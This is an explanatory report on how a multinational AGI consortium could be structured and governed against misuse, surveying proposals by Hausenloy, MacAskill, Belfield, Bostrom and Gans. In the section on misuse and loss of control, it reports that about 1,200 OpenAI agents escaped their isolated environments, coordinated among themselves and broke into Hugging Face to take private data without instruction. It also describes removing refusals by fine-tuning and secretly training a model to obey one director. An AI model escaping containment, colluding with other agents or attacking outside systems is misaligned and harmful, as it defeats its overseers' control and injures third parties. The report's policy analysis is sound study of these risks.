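# How to organise and govern an AGI development consortium so that the system is not misused

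## What an AGI consortium is and whose misuse it must prevent

An AGI consortium is a body through which several governments, companies or both jointly fund, build and control an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has set one up, though researchers have drafted designs since at least 2023. Much of the interest comes from cost. If the largest AI systems come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, few companies or states could pay for one alone, and partners who pay will want a say over the result. The consortium would hold a system able to do almost any mental work that people do, so its founders would have to decide, before the system exists, how to stop anyone, including themselves, from using it to cause serious harm or gain illegitimate power.

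### What the consortium would hold

AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people, though some definitions are more demanding than others. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must be able to do essentially all such tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

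The difference could have legal effects. Under the draft treaty attached to MacAskill's note, definitive arrangements must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee decides whether AGI has arrived. Such a committee would have been needed in September 2026. After OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

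A consortium must physically guard the file that holds its AI model's weights, the numbers that make up most of the model and determine what it does with any input. In training, computers work through enormous amounts of data and set the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's output improves. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet carried out.

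Training a model is slow and expensive, but copying the finished weights is quick and cheap. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer's permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples and costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a good legal assistant, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

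Developers who want to keep the model's weights to themselves offer structured access instead. Customers send requests to a service, while the weights stay on the developer's machines and the developer can check requests, keep records and close accounts. Belfield weighs this against sending the weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which would fine-tune them for local uses. He compares the licensing arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations under international inspection. This comparison makes licensing look somewhat safer than it is, because an inspector can detect diverted uranium from the shortfall in the stock, but copying the weights leaves no shortfall to find.

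### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people use the system for serious harm or illegitimate power. Loss of control means the system itself acts against the wishes of those who run it. OpenAI lost control in this sense in 2026. According to *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager 2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their isolated environments, set up a message board and planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. They broke in and took private information, and no human had told them to. If a member of staff had ordered the same attack, it would have been misuse, and Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

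The same safeguard may therefore protect against both misuse and loss of control. Strict limits on what can leave the data centre stop a spy from copying the weights and a model from copying itself. A switch that shuts the computers down works whether the trouble comes from the model or from soldiers who have occupied the building. MacAskill's draft for Forethought includes both dangers in its definition of a "safe" model, which developers have tested to minimise the risk of losing control of it and which cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans.

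The problems of controlling an AI and preventing its misuse overlap, but an obedient model can still be misused. A model that does exactly what its operators want is ideal for an operator with bad intentions, whereas human accomplices can refuse, leak or stall. Making AI controllable therefore makes it more important who controls it. The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. If an engineer secretly trains a model to serve him, everyone else at the consortium will see a system that disobeys them, but this is misuse, because a person caused it.

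### Five possible misusers

An outside customer starts with only an account. MacAskill's draft gives the example of a member of a terrorist group, who could rent access and ask for help making a novel bioweapon. If the consortium licenses the weights to outside companies, some customers will hold the weights themselves. Belfield would have inspectors watch these licensed bodies for copying and for fine-tuning that gives a model dangerous abilities.

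Anyone who steals the model's weights avoids all the checks that the consortium can apply to users of its service. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the consortium's network and copied the weights could run the model on its own machines, train away its refusals and use it for years, perhaps without the consortium ever learning of the theft. In 2024 Belfield judged, using the research institute RAND's five security levels, that no AI company could yet be expected to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone the most capable states.

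An employee already has legitimate access. The standard example of someone who misused it is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed secrets to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important of the project's many spies and notes that he was a refugee from Germany with British citizenship. This matters for a joint project because he was a citizen of an allied country, although several of the other spies were Americans.

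The consortium's leaders could misuse the system without stealing it. A director and two or three trusted engineers might train the next version of the model to rank the director's private orders above the consortium's rules, and supply that version to every ministry that uses the service. When Belfield calls a project prone to misuse, he mainly means this kind of abuse, in which those who deploy the AI use it to manipulate or control other people, concentrate power, or erode democracy from within. Under MacAskill's draft, the members would use the instructions that shape the model's behaviour to forbid loyalty to any single person or country.

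A member government can misuse the system by acting alone or through its votes. Acting alone, it could send troops or officials into the data centres on its soil. In its note, Forethought raises the possibility that the United States takes full control of them once AGI exists. The United States has excluded partners before, when it denied Britain and Canada the bomb after the war even though both had given research and scientists to the Manhattan Project.

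A majority can do harm less conspicuously by following the consortium's own procedures. Governments with enough votes might validly approve a campaign of cyberattacks against a rival outside the consortium. This breaks no rule unless the consortium has a rule against it that the majority cannot change, so defining misuse as "unauthorised use" would be too narrow.

### When a safeguard against one helps another

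Hausenloy and his co-authors want their proposed laboratory to be among the most secure places on Earth. They would cut its systems off from the internet, divide scientists into compartments, check their backgrounds, monitor their lives, and make them sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as proof that a large project can be kept secret.

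The same project also shows how secrecy can weaken oversight. Belfield recounts that the American government ran much of the project's money through an account hidden from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. Secrecy failed to stop Fuchs, who worked inside the project, but it kept most of the people responsible for supervising the project from learning about it. An AGI consortium would face the same difficulty. Threatening anyone who talks with prison would deter an engineer who has found out what the director is training the model to do as much as a spy who wants to sell the weights. Belfield also blames secrecy for poor judgement at the top, citing the American panics over a supposed "bomber gap" and "missile gap" in the Cold War. His remedies are a culture of internal debate, strong protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by legislators and courts. None of these requires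 the consortium to publish its weights, which suggests that it could keep them secret while opening its decisions to inspection. The two cannot always be separated cleanly, since a record of decisions about a training run may show a rival how to build the model.

Choosing where to put the computers raises a similar conflict. Spreading them over several countries makes them harder for one government to seize, but each new site gives thieves another target, and Forethought's note concedes that more participants could make information security harder. A designer who worries mainly about foreign spies will therefore want one fortified site, while one who worries mainly about the country hosting that site will want several.

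### Proposals since 2023

Most of the detail in this field comes from five proposals, including the four described here. In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single laboratory, MAGIC, and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in a paper dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, somewhat like the F-35 fighter programme. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more commercial model, "open global investment", in which private companies build AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer on AI policy, also proposed an international project that year.

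MacAskill modelled his January 2026 plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. At the plan's core, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. MacAskill presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

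It is debatable whether pooling the work reduces misuse at all. Belfield ranks an allied project as more resistant to misuse than a private one, and a national project as the least resistant, though this ranking is his own judgement and not based on measurement. He argues that partners in a joint project have to share and discuss evidence, and that allies who dislike what they see can withdraw, so no single leader can easily act in secret. Forethought's note agrees that an international project is better in this respect than a purely American government one. But it lists concentration and abuse of power among an international project's drawbacks relative to regulated private companies, because the project would be more centralised. The two views are compatible, because governments in a joint project can check each other in a way that a single government cannot, but if those checks fail, there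 may be no rival AGI outside the project.

### Who builds frontier AI today

Companies, mostly American and Chinese, lead AI development. The American leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Tencent is among the Chinese developers. Private AI investment in the United States reached almost $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford University data cited in Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). That comparison excludes state funding. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match either country on its own. This gives such states a reason to combine.

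On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the laboratory's starting resources at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

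As of early December 2026, EFAI is the closest publicly known project to an AGI consortium, though it is still not very close to being one. Its programme covers models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. The member states also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of high-end chips, roughly a thousand times as many or more.

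Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a public consortium that gathers the states' computing capacity and owns a laboratory. The laboratory is a separate non-profit company that hires the researchers and chooses the projects. The founders have not yet decided on the licences for its models, so it is unclear who will be allowed to download the weights.

Other joint projects are narrower. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the physics laboratory CERN and the French company Mistral plan a shared model, Flare, for particle collisions. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a large computing cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The project pools hardware, but the models stay with their owners. Nineteen EU states have started an industrial AI programme of more than €10 billion, according to Krempl (2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*).

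The leading American developers cooperate more readily on rules than on building AI. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are working on a self-regulatory body for their industry, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Trager sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing, the two governments that matter most, will agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI.

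With no AGI consortium to observe, evidence has to come from older joint projects, from the record of AI companies and from arithmetic on the proposed rules. The founders of one would face seven choices, and the early answers narrow the later ones:

1. Who builds the system, under what legal form, and may anyone else build a rival?
2. Who may join, on what terms do members stay, and what can they take with them when they leave?
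3. How many votes does each member hold, and which decisions need more than a simple majority?
4. Who holds the weights and the computers, and how many holders must agree before anyone can use them?
5. Which people may use the system, and for which purposes?
6. Who watches the staff and the leaders, and with what power to stop them?
7. What prevents the members from repealing these rules, or simply ignoring them, once the system works?

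## Choosing who builds the system and whether anyone else may

The founders have to decide who will own the model, who will train it and who will have final authority over its use. Researchers have proposed six main arrangements. Some would also ban outsiders from building a comparable system, and that ban may matter more for preventing misuse than the legal form.

### Who owns, builds and decides

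The most centralised arrangement is MAGIC, the exclusive laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. States would sign a treaty, fund the laboratory jointly and recruit leading researchers from around the world to work there. The staff would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and make them provably safe before moving on to stronger ones. Outside the laboratory, the signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so the limit would have stopped companies from training another model of that size, even though GPT-4 was already on sale. The paper does not address how to persuade governments to accept this plan.

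Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, an organisation of member governments would own the finished models and other intellectual property, but would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. The governments would choose the contractor, set limits on how the model may behave and decide when to deploy it. They would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt alone. Hiring a company gives the project an experienced team from the start. However, the governments would know the model mainly through the company that built it, and a few of the company's engineers could tamper with the model more easily than a government could detect it.

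Belfield's partnership would give companies a larger share of the project. The American government would bring allied governments and companies together, much as it did for the F-35, with one lead contractor and subcontractors from the participating countries. The partners would first commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, then use them to train a single pilot model, and pay for another round only if the pilot went well. Belfield thinks nationalisation is unlikely, since buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke a legal and political fight. He also thinks the American government would probably make decisions after consulting the other members, who could object or leave, rather than put them to a vote.

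*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sets out a plan in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including governments that the host country regards as rivals. Each company's board would run it under regulation by the host government, which could block products it considered unsafe but would promise not to nationalise the company. If the host wanted a single national champion, it could also let that company buy up its competitors and deny those competitors advanced chips.

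Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to go to many people, but a company can sell its shares widely without spreading control. He illustrates his plan with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1% of all the shares, all in the top class, and the public held the other 99% in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

Countries other than the United States and China could also build a system of their own. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computers but too few to compete alone. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff to a few shared research sites, and appointed managers would run the project under the members' supervision. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* similarly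 proposes a company that middle powers would found with private partners. The bridge powers' partnership would start far behind. The G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, about 7% of the American total, according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use.

The blueprint lets the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Leaving this open may make it easier to get governments to sign, but almost all the protection against outside misuse depends on that choice. The partnership also cannot stop American or Chinese companies from building their own systems, so it would add one more frontier developer from which someone could buy or steal a model to misuse.

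Companies could also make an agreement among themselves. Each would keep its own models and staff but promise, for example, to finish certain tests before a release or to pause when its models reached a certain level of ability. The leading developers profess public-spirited aims, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that they are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors to market. An agreement would let each company slow down without losing ground to the other signatories.

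Competition law makes such an agreement risky. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to delay or withhold products limits supply, which is close to what these laws exist to prevent. Good motives may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Companies could probably defend a shared testing method more easily than a shared decision about when to release their products.

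A government could grant an exemption, and Bostrom suggests that the United States could waive antitrust enforcement for a chosen company. A waiver broad enough to permit any joint pause might also let the companies divide up customers or keep prices high, so it would have to list exactly which agreements it covers. It also would not bind companies that refuse to sign those agreements.

### Private, national and allied projects compared

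Belfield ranked a private project, a national one and an allied one under American leadership on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistant to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
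| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

A "secure" project can stop outsiders from stealing its models, and a "safe" one tests them thoroughly before deployment. A "non-adversarial" project avoids a harmful race, and a "peaceful" one does not provoke instability or war. All seven rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he adds that researchers in the field disagree on the answer. The ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. A national project might be slightly or much more secure than an allied one, so adding the ranks up would be a mistake.

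The national project ranks first at preventing misuse by thieves and last at preventing misuse by its own government. The allied project ranks second against thieves and first against government misuse. Belfield ranks it first on misuse partly because several parties would share in its decisions, yet he also expects the American government to have the final say. The allies' main power would then be the threat to leave. That threat is serious while the project still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but much weaker once the finished model is in an American data centre guarded by American security services, as Belfield proposes. The allied project therefore deserves its first place only if the agreement gives allies some power that lasts after training.

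### The case for staying near the status quo

Much of what Bostrom proposes already exists. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few people control both. Courts have long protected property and settled shareholder disputes, whereas a new treaty body would have to establish its authority while handling a technology that every member wanted to control. Negotiating the treaty could take years, and AGI might arrive first. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could keep its secrets if it hired staff from all over the world, some with diplomatic protection.

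Shareholders have a reason to defend the company against its host government. If pension funds, foreign governments and American politicians all owned part of it, a president who tried to seize it would antagonise them all. The company and the government could each obstruct the other, a check that a nationalised project lacks. Rival states could buy a stake and might feel less need to race, though Bostrom admits that this would not make them give up their own projects today.

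Bostrom also argues that his plan is fairer than nationalisation, since an American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is about 0.96 for a project in which Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any, and he estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. The difference is small, and both figures are close to the maximum. The comparison also treats a citizen's vote and an investor's shares as the same kind of influence, although a rich person can buy more shares but not more votes.

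A reader discussing *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in this reader's view had made the world more dangerous and should not profit from it. The objection matters for control as well as fairness, because those who already own the companies would begin with the most shares.

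A company's directors also have less reason to prevent harm to people who own no part of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may spend too little on reducing risks when the damage falls on others or is hard to trace. Bostrom would let charities buy shares and let the company register as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to put other aims before profit. He relies on government regulation for the rest.

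Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI begins to improve very quickly. He suggests that the company meet regularly with senior officials, perhaps including the president, or that government representatives be placed inside the company. Either arrangement would help with safety but weaken the separation between company and government that makes his plan attractive. A president and a chief executive who work together every week are less likely to obstruct each other, and could use the same working relationship to abuse the system for political ends.

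Bostrom's case is strongest against waiting for an ideal treaty while companies build AGI without one. It is less convincing that his proposal would protect against the company's own leaders, because that protection depends on who holds the votes and whether the government stays at a distance.

### What a monopoly prevents and what it makes worse

A developer with no close rivals can take its time. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is speeding up its own development. A monopolist can also keep a dangerous product off the market by refusing to sell it. Bostrom notes that when several companies compete, another company may sell a harmful product that one of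 them has given up.

A ban on rivals also leaves fewer models for outsiders to obtain. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that publishing a model's weights gives more people a chance to misuse them. Once the weights are published, nobody can take them back. The ban therefore helps more against terrorists looking for a careless supplier than against a foreign intelligence service, which would have fewer targets but could concentrate on the most important one.

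Misuse within the consortium is more dangerous if the consortium has a monopoly. Suppose a director secretly trains the world's only AGI to obey him. Engineers who suspect this cannot leave for a competitor, and governments have no comparable system to test the model or defend themselves against it. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that a closed AGI would give the company or government that held it unprecedented power, while open release would let different groups keep each other in check.

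That argument assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of making an AGI do what its users intend. It also fits some dangers better than others. An opposition party with its own AGI might be able to expose a government's propaganda or find weak points in its surveillance. An AGI would not protect a city in the same way against a group that used another AGI to make a pathogen, because the defenders would have to stop every attempt.

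Belfield answers that rising costs are concentrating power anyway. By his count, only the four or five largest technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, so his partnership might reduce perhaps four projects to one. But the most serious step in that reduction is from two developers to one, because a misused system would then have no rival.

Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several should build AGI. He argues that competition should bring lower prices and faster progress, as it usually does, if AGI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, but that a race between several companies could be disastrous if AGI carries extraordinary risks that require careful coordination. People who disagree about a monopoly often do so because they disagree about which of these descriptions fits AGI.

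One intermediate option, which Hausenloy and his co-authors mention, is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its scientific direction. Another is for the consortium to license a second developer that follows the same security rules under different leaders. Its staff could test the main project's claims and would notice if that project's model behaved strangely. Adding a second developer would cost more, give thieves another target and bring back some of the pressure to race. Founders who take the danger from their own leaders seriously should probably accept those drawbacks.

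Setting up a joint project does not create a monopoly. While Intelsat was building its satellite network, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a competitor, Intersputnik. A consortium that wanted to be the only developer would need a separate agreement with every country able to build AGI, and Bostrom thinks the United States and China are currently far from accepting one.

### Why a well-meaning developer cannot hold back its rivals

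The economist Joshua Gans, writing with OpenAI in mind, concludes that finishing first and selling a safer product would not let a consortium do without a ban, even under favourable assumptions (*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, *Management Science*, 2025). In his model, a safe version of AGI is possible and some funders will give up profit to supply it. As he explains in a blog post on an earlier draft, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, the well-meaning developer wants people to use as little unrestricted AGI as possible, but it has to cover its costs. Profit-seeking rivals can also build AGI, at considerable expense. Some customers will pay more for an unrestricted version, while others do not care.

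Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 customers would each pay $10 for safe AGI. Thirty of them would each pay $30 for an unrestricted version, and the other 70 would pay the same for either. Developing AGI costs $900, and running it costs nothing.

- A profit-seeking company with no competitor sells the unrestricted version to the 30 for $30 and the safe version to the 70 for $10. It takes in $1,600.
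- The well-meaning developer with no competitor sells only the safe version, to all 100, and takes in $1,000.
- If the well-meaning developer is already in the market, competition can push the price of safe AGI down to nothing. The 30 will then pay a rival at most $20 for the unrestricted version, so it takes in $600.

If the well-meaning developer finishes first, it can keep the rival out, because $600 does not cover the $900 cost of development. But the rival would gain $1,600 by winning the race, so it can afford to spend more on it than a developer whose income can never exceed $1,000. Gans therefore expects the profit-seeking rival to finish first.

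He also considers a rival that finds it worthwhile to enter the market late. Competition would then lower the price of unrestricted AGI, and more people would use it. The well-meaning developer would defeat its own purpose by competing hard, so it has little reason to hurry, and people end up using much the same AGI whether or not the developer exists.

Gans changed his explanation slightly between versions. In the working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, a developer that is competing has neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted use. In the published paper, it can limit such use, but only at "a prohibitive financial cost". A group of rich governments can run a project at a loss for years, so it might be able to bear a cost that a charity could not. The published result is therefore slightly more encouraging for a state-funded consortium than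 the earlier one, though Gans does not model such a consortium.

He does not model a ban on rivals either, but his reasoning suggests that a company that could not sell its AGI would have no commercial reason to race. In the example, the consortium would earn its $1,000 whenever it finished, so it could spend longer on testing. If development cost $1,200, the members would have to contribute the missing $200. But the 30 customers would still want the unrestricted version, so someone could make money by smuggling it or by setting up in a country that had not joined the ban.

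The consortium would also have to stay well-meaning. A profit-seeking monopolist in Gans's model sells both versions, because that brings in the most money. If the member governments came to care more about income than safety, they would have the same reason to sell unrestricted AGI, and the ban would protect them from competition.

### How long restricting access protects anyone

Without a ban, the value of restricting access depends on what other developers publish. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Suppose that on 1 January a consortium finishes a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and lets only vetted laboratories use it. At that lag, an open model with a similar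 ability would appear around 1 May. Anyone could download it and train away its refusals, and the consortium would have no record of it. Even if the consortium kept vetting its own customers for years, a terrorist could use the open model instead.

A four-month head start can still be useful. Software companies could fix many of the flaws a new model had found before attackers had a model that could find them too. But four months is too short to develop a new vaccine and distribute it around the world. The consortium would therefore need a plan for using the head start that restricting access provides.

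The length of the lag is uncertain. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues give a lag of about three months for some open models in certain abilities, and more than six months for open models generally. These figures would move the date in the example to 1 April or to some time after 1 July. The general lag may also be a poor guide to the lag for a particular dangerous skill. Abecassis and colleagues expect the lag to grow if national security agencies start to prevent the release of powerful open models.

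A consortium could try to lengthen its lead by spending more. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year. If outside developers kept to that trend, and cost rose in proportion to size, they would take about 15 months to match a run three times as large as theirs and about 32 months to match one ten times as large, the multiples MacAskill suggests. The real lead would probably be shorter, because competitors learn from each other's methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best models while spending less.

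An effective ban on large training runs could protect people while it lasted, but only from abilities that developers could not reach with smaller runs. Open models that people had already downloaded would remain in use, and their owners could keep fine-tuning them with runs far smaller than those the ban covers.

### Licensing the largest training runs

MacAskill's treaty text requires members to get the organisation's approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. They must also accept oversight to confirm that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research, since a country with such a model might quickly catch up with the consortium. Non-members that exceed the limit without permission lose their good standing and are shut out of trade in AI. In the plan's summary, which is stricter, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the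 project.

A ban applies equally to everyone outside the project, whereas an approval system lets whoever controls the organisation's vote favour some applicants over others. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither approvals nor changes to the limit, so both would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself. It could approve training runs by American companies and refuse those of everyone else.

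Belfield would reach a similar result through the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. When the next generation arrived, the partnership could sell its old chips to others. Private companies could still train smaller models without permission. But the partnership would depend on the chipmakers' cooperation, and a country able to make its own advanced chips could ignore the arrangement.

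A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, and one two-hundredth of the largest training run that Belfield considered possible by 2030. It restricts how much computing a developer uses, which is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every *h* years, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁷ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) FLOP after *t* years. With a halving every year, chosen only for illustration, it would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years and about 10²⁴ after ten. The consortium would have no right to inspect a model trained just below the fixed limit after three years, even though matching that model at the start would have required almost 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

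Both MacAskill and Hausenloy would let the consortium adjust its limit, but each reduction would bring more developers under the rule. Hausenloy and his co-authors quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train the most advanced models in 2023. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 30 organisations, though they would have much more trouble with thousands of universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Hausenloy and his co-authors accept that a limit based on computing power may eventually become unworkable.

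That could happen suddenly if AI began to improve itself. MacAskill describes a scenario in which training methods become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. To keep restricting the same abilities, the consortium would have to lower its limit from 10²⁷ to 10²² FLOP, only five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Far more organisations could then build the system than any inspectors could monitor, unless the consortium kept the new methods secret by protecting what its researchers knew as carefully as the model's weights.

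## Setting the terms for joining, staying and leaving

A limit on outside training runs binds only the countries that accept it, so the consortium has to make compliance more attractive to them than pursuing a rival project. It also has to decide what each member may see, because a government that leaves keeps what its staff have learned. William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has the most detailed membership rules so far, although it has no clause on withdrawal.

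### The nine founders

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply machines, materials or parts that advanced chip factories cannot do without. The smaller democracies would first form a coalition to bargain with the United States. The founders would settle the terms before inviting other countries, because a small group can agree faster.

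MacAskill leaves Taiwan out as a founder to make China more likely to join, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips and plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Taiwan could apply later, and the treaty text includes an invitation to it under the name "Chinese Taipei". China is not a founder either, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. Belfield, by contrast, counts Taiwan among the allies who would start the project and calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", given AI's military uses and the risk of espionage.

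Leaving Taiwan out has a drawback that MacAskill does not discuss. In his scheme, only founders hold parts of the key to the model's weights and can use the switches that shut down the computers. Taiwan would have neither, although the project would depend on its factories more than on anyone else's. The members would also want Taiwan to refuse chips to countries that break the rules, which could include China, its most dangerous neighbour.

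A broader objection to this list is that the nine founders have about 9% of the world's population, and none of them is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. MacAskill concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop a single nation from making all the decisions. This is a reply to people who would prefer a purely American project, but not to people who think nobody should build AGI until more of humanity has a say. The narrow membership also matters for misuse, because the founders will decide what counts as misuse. A country outside the group cannot insist that they forbid, for example, selling surveillance tools to a dictator in a neighbouring country.

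Joining later would not solve this for poor countries, because only countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a seat would then cost more than $10 billion. Many governments spend less than that in total each year. The rule could even exclude a founder. If the eight smaller founders divided their joint 15% stake according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and no seat. The consortium could instead guarantee every founder a seat and let groups of small investors elect a governor together, as groups of countries do at the International Monetary Fund.

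### Later members, companies and China

Any government that buys equity and accepts the rules may join later. Turning away a willing applicant is a major decision under MacAskill's voting rule, so the United States could not do it without support from other founders. Companies may also invest, but they receive profits without votes. In his summary, any company may invest, but in the treaty text only companies worth more than $1 trillion are invited to.

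Companies that invest without voting rights would help to pay for training, and the prospect of profit might win the technology industry's support. Denying them votes stops an AI developer from voting on its own contract. But companies can still lobby their home governments, and the US government would hold most of the votes.

China could join on the same terms as any other late member. It would then have to get approval for its largest training runs and let the consortium check them. Belfield's fear of espionage is most serious if membership gives Chinese engineers access to the weights, but membership need not include that access. China could own shares, use the service and read test results without sending anyone into the data centres. Beijing probably would not accept this, because it would be giving up its own frontier development for a minority stake in a project run mainly from Washington.

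The two governments are discussing something much more modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

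According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to reduce AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The governments left this agreement out of every written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree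 on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue. The presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

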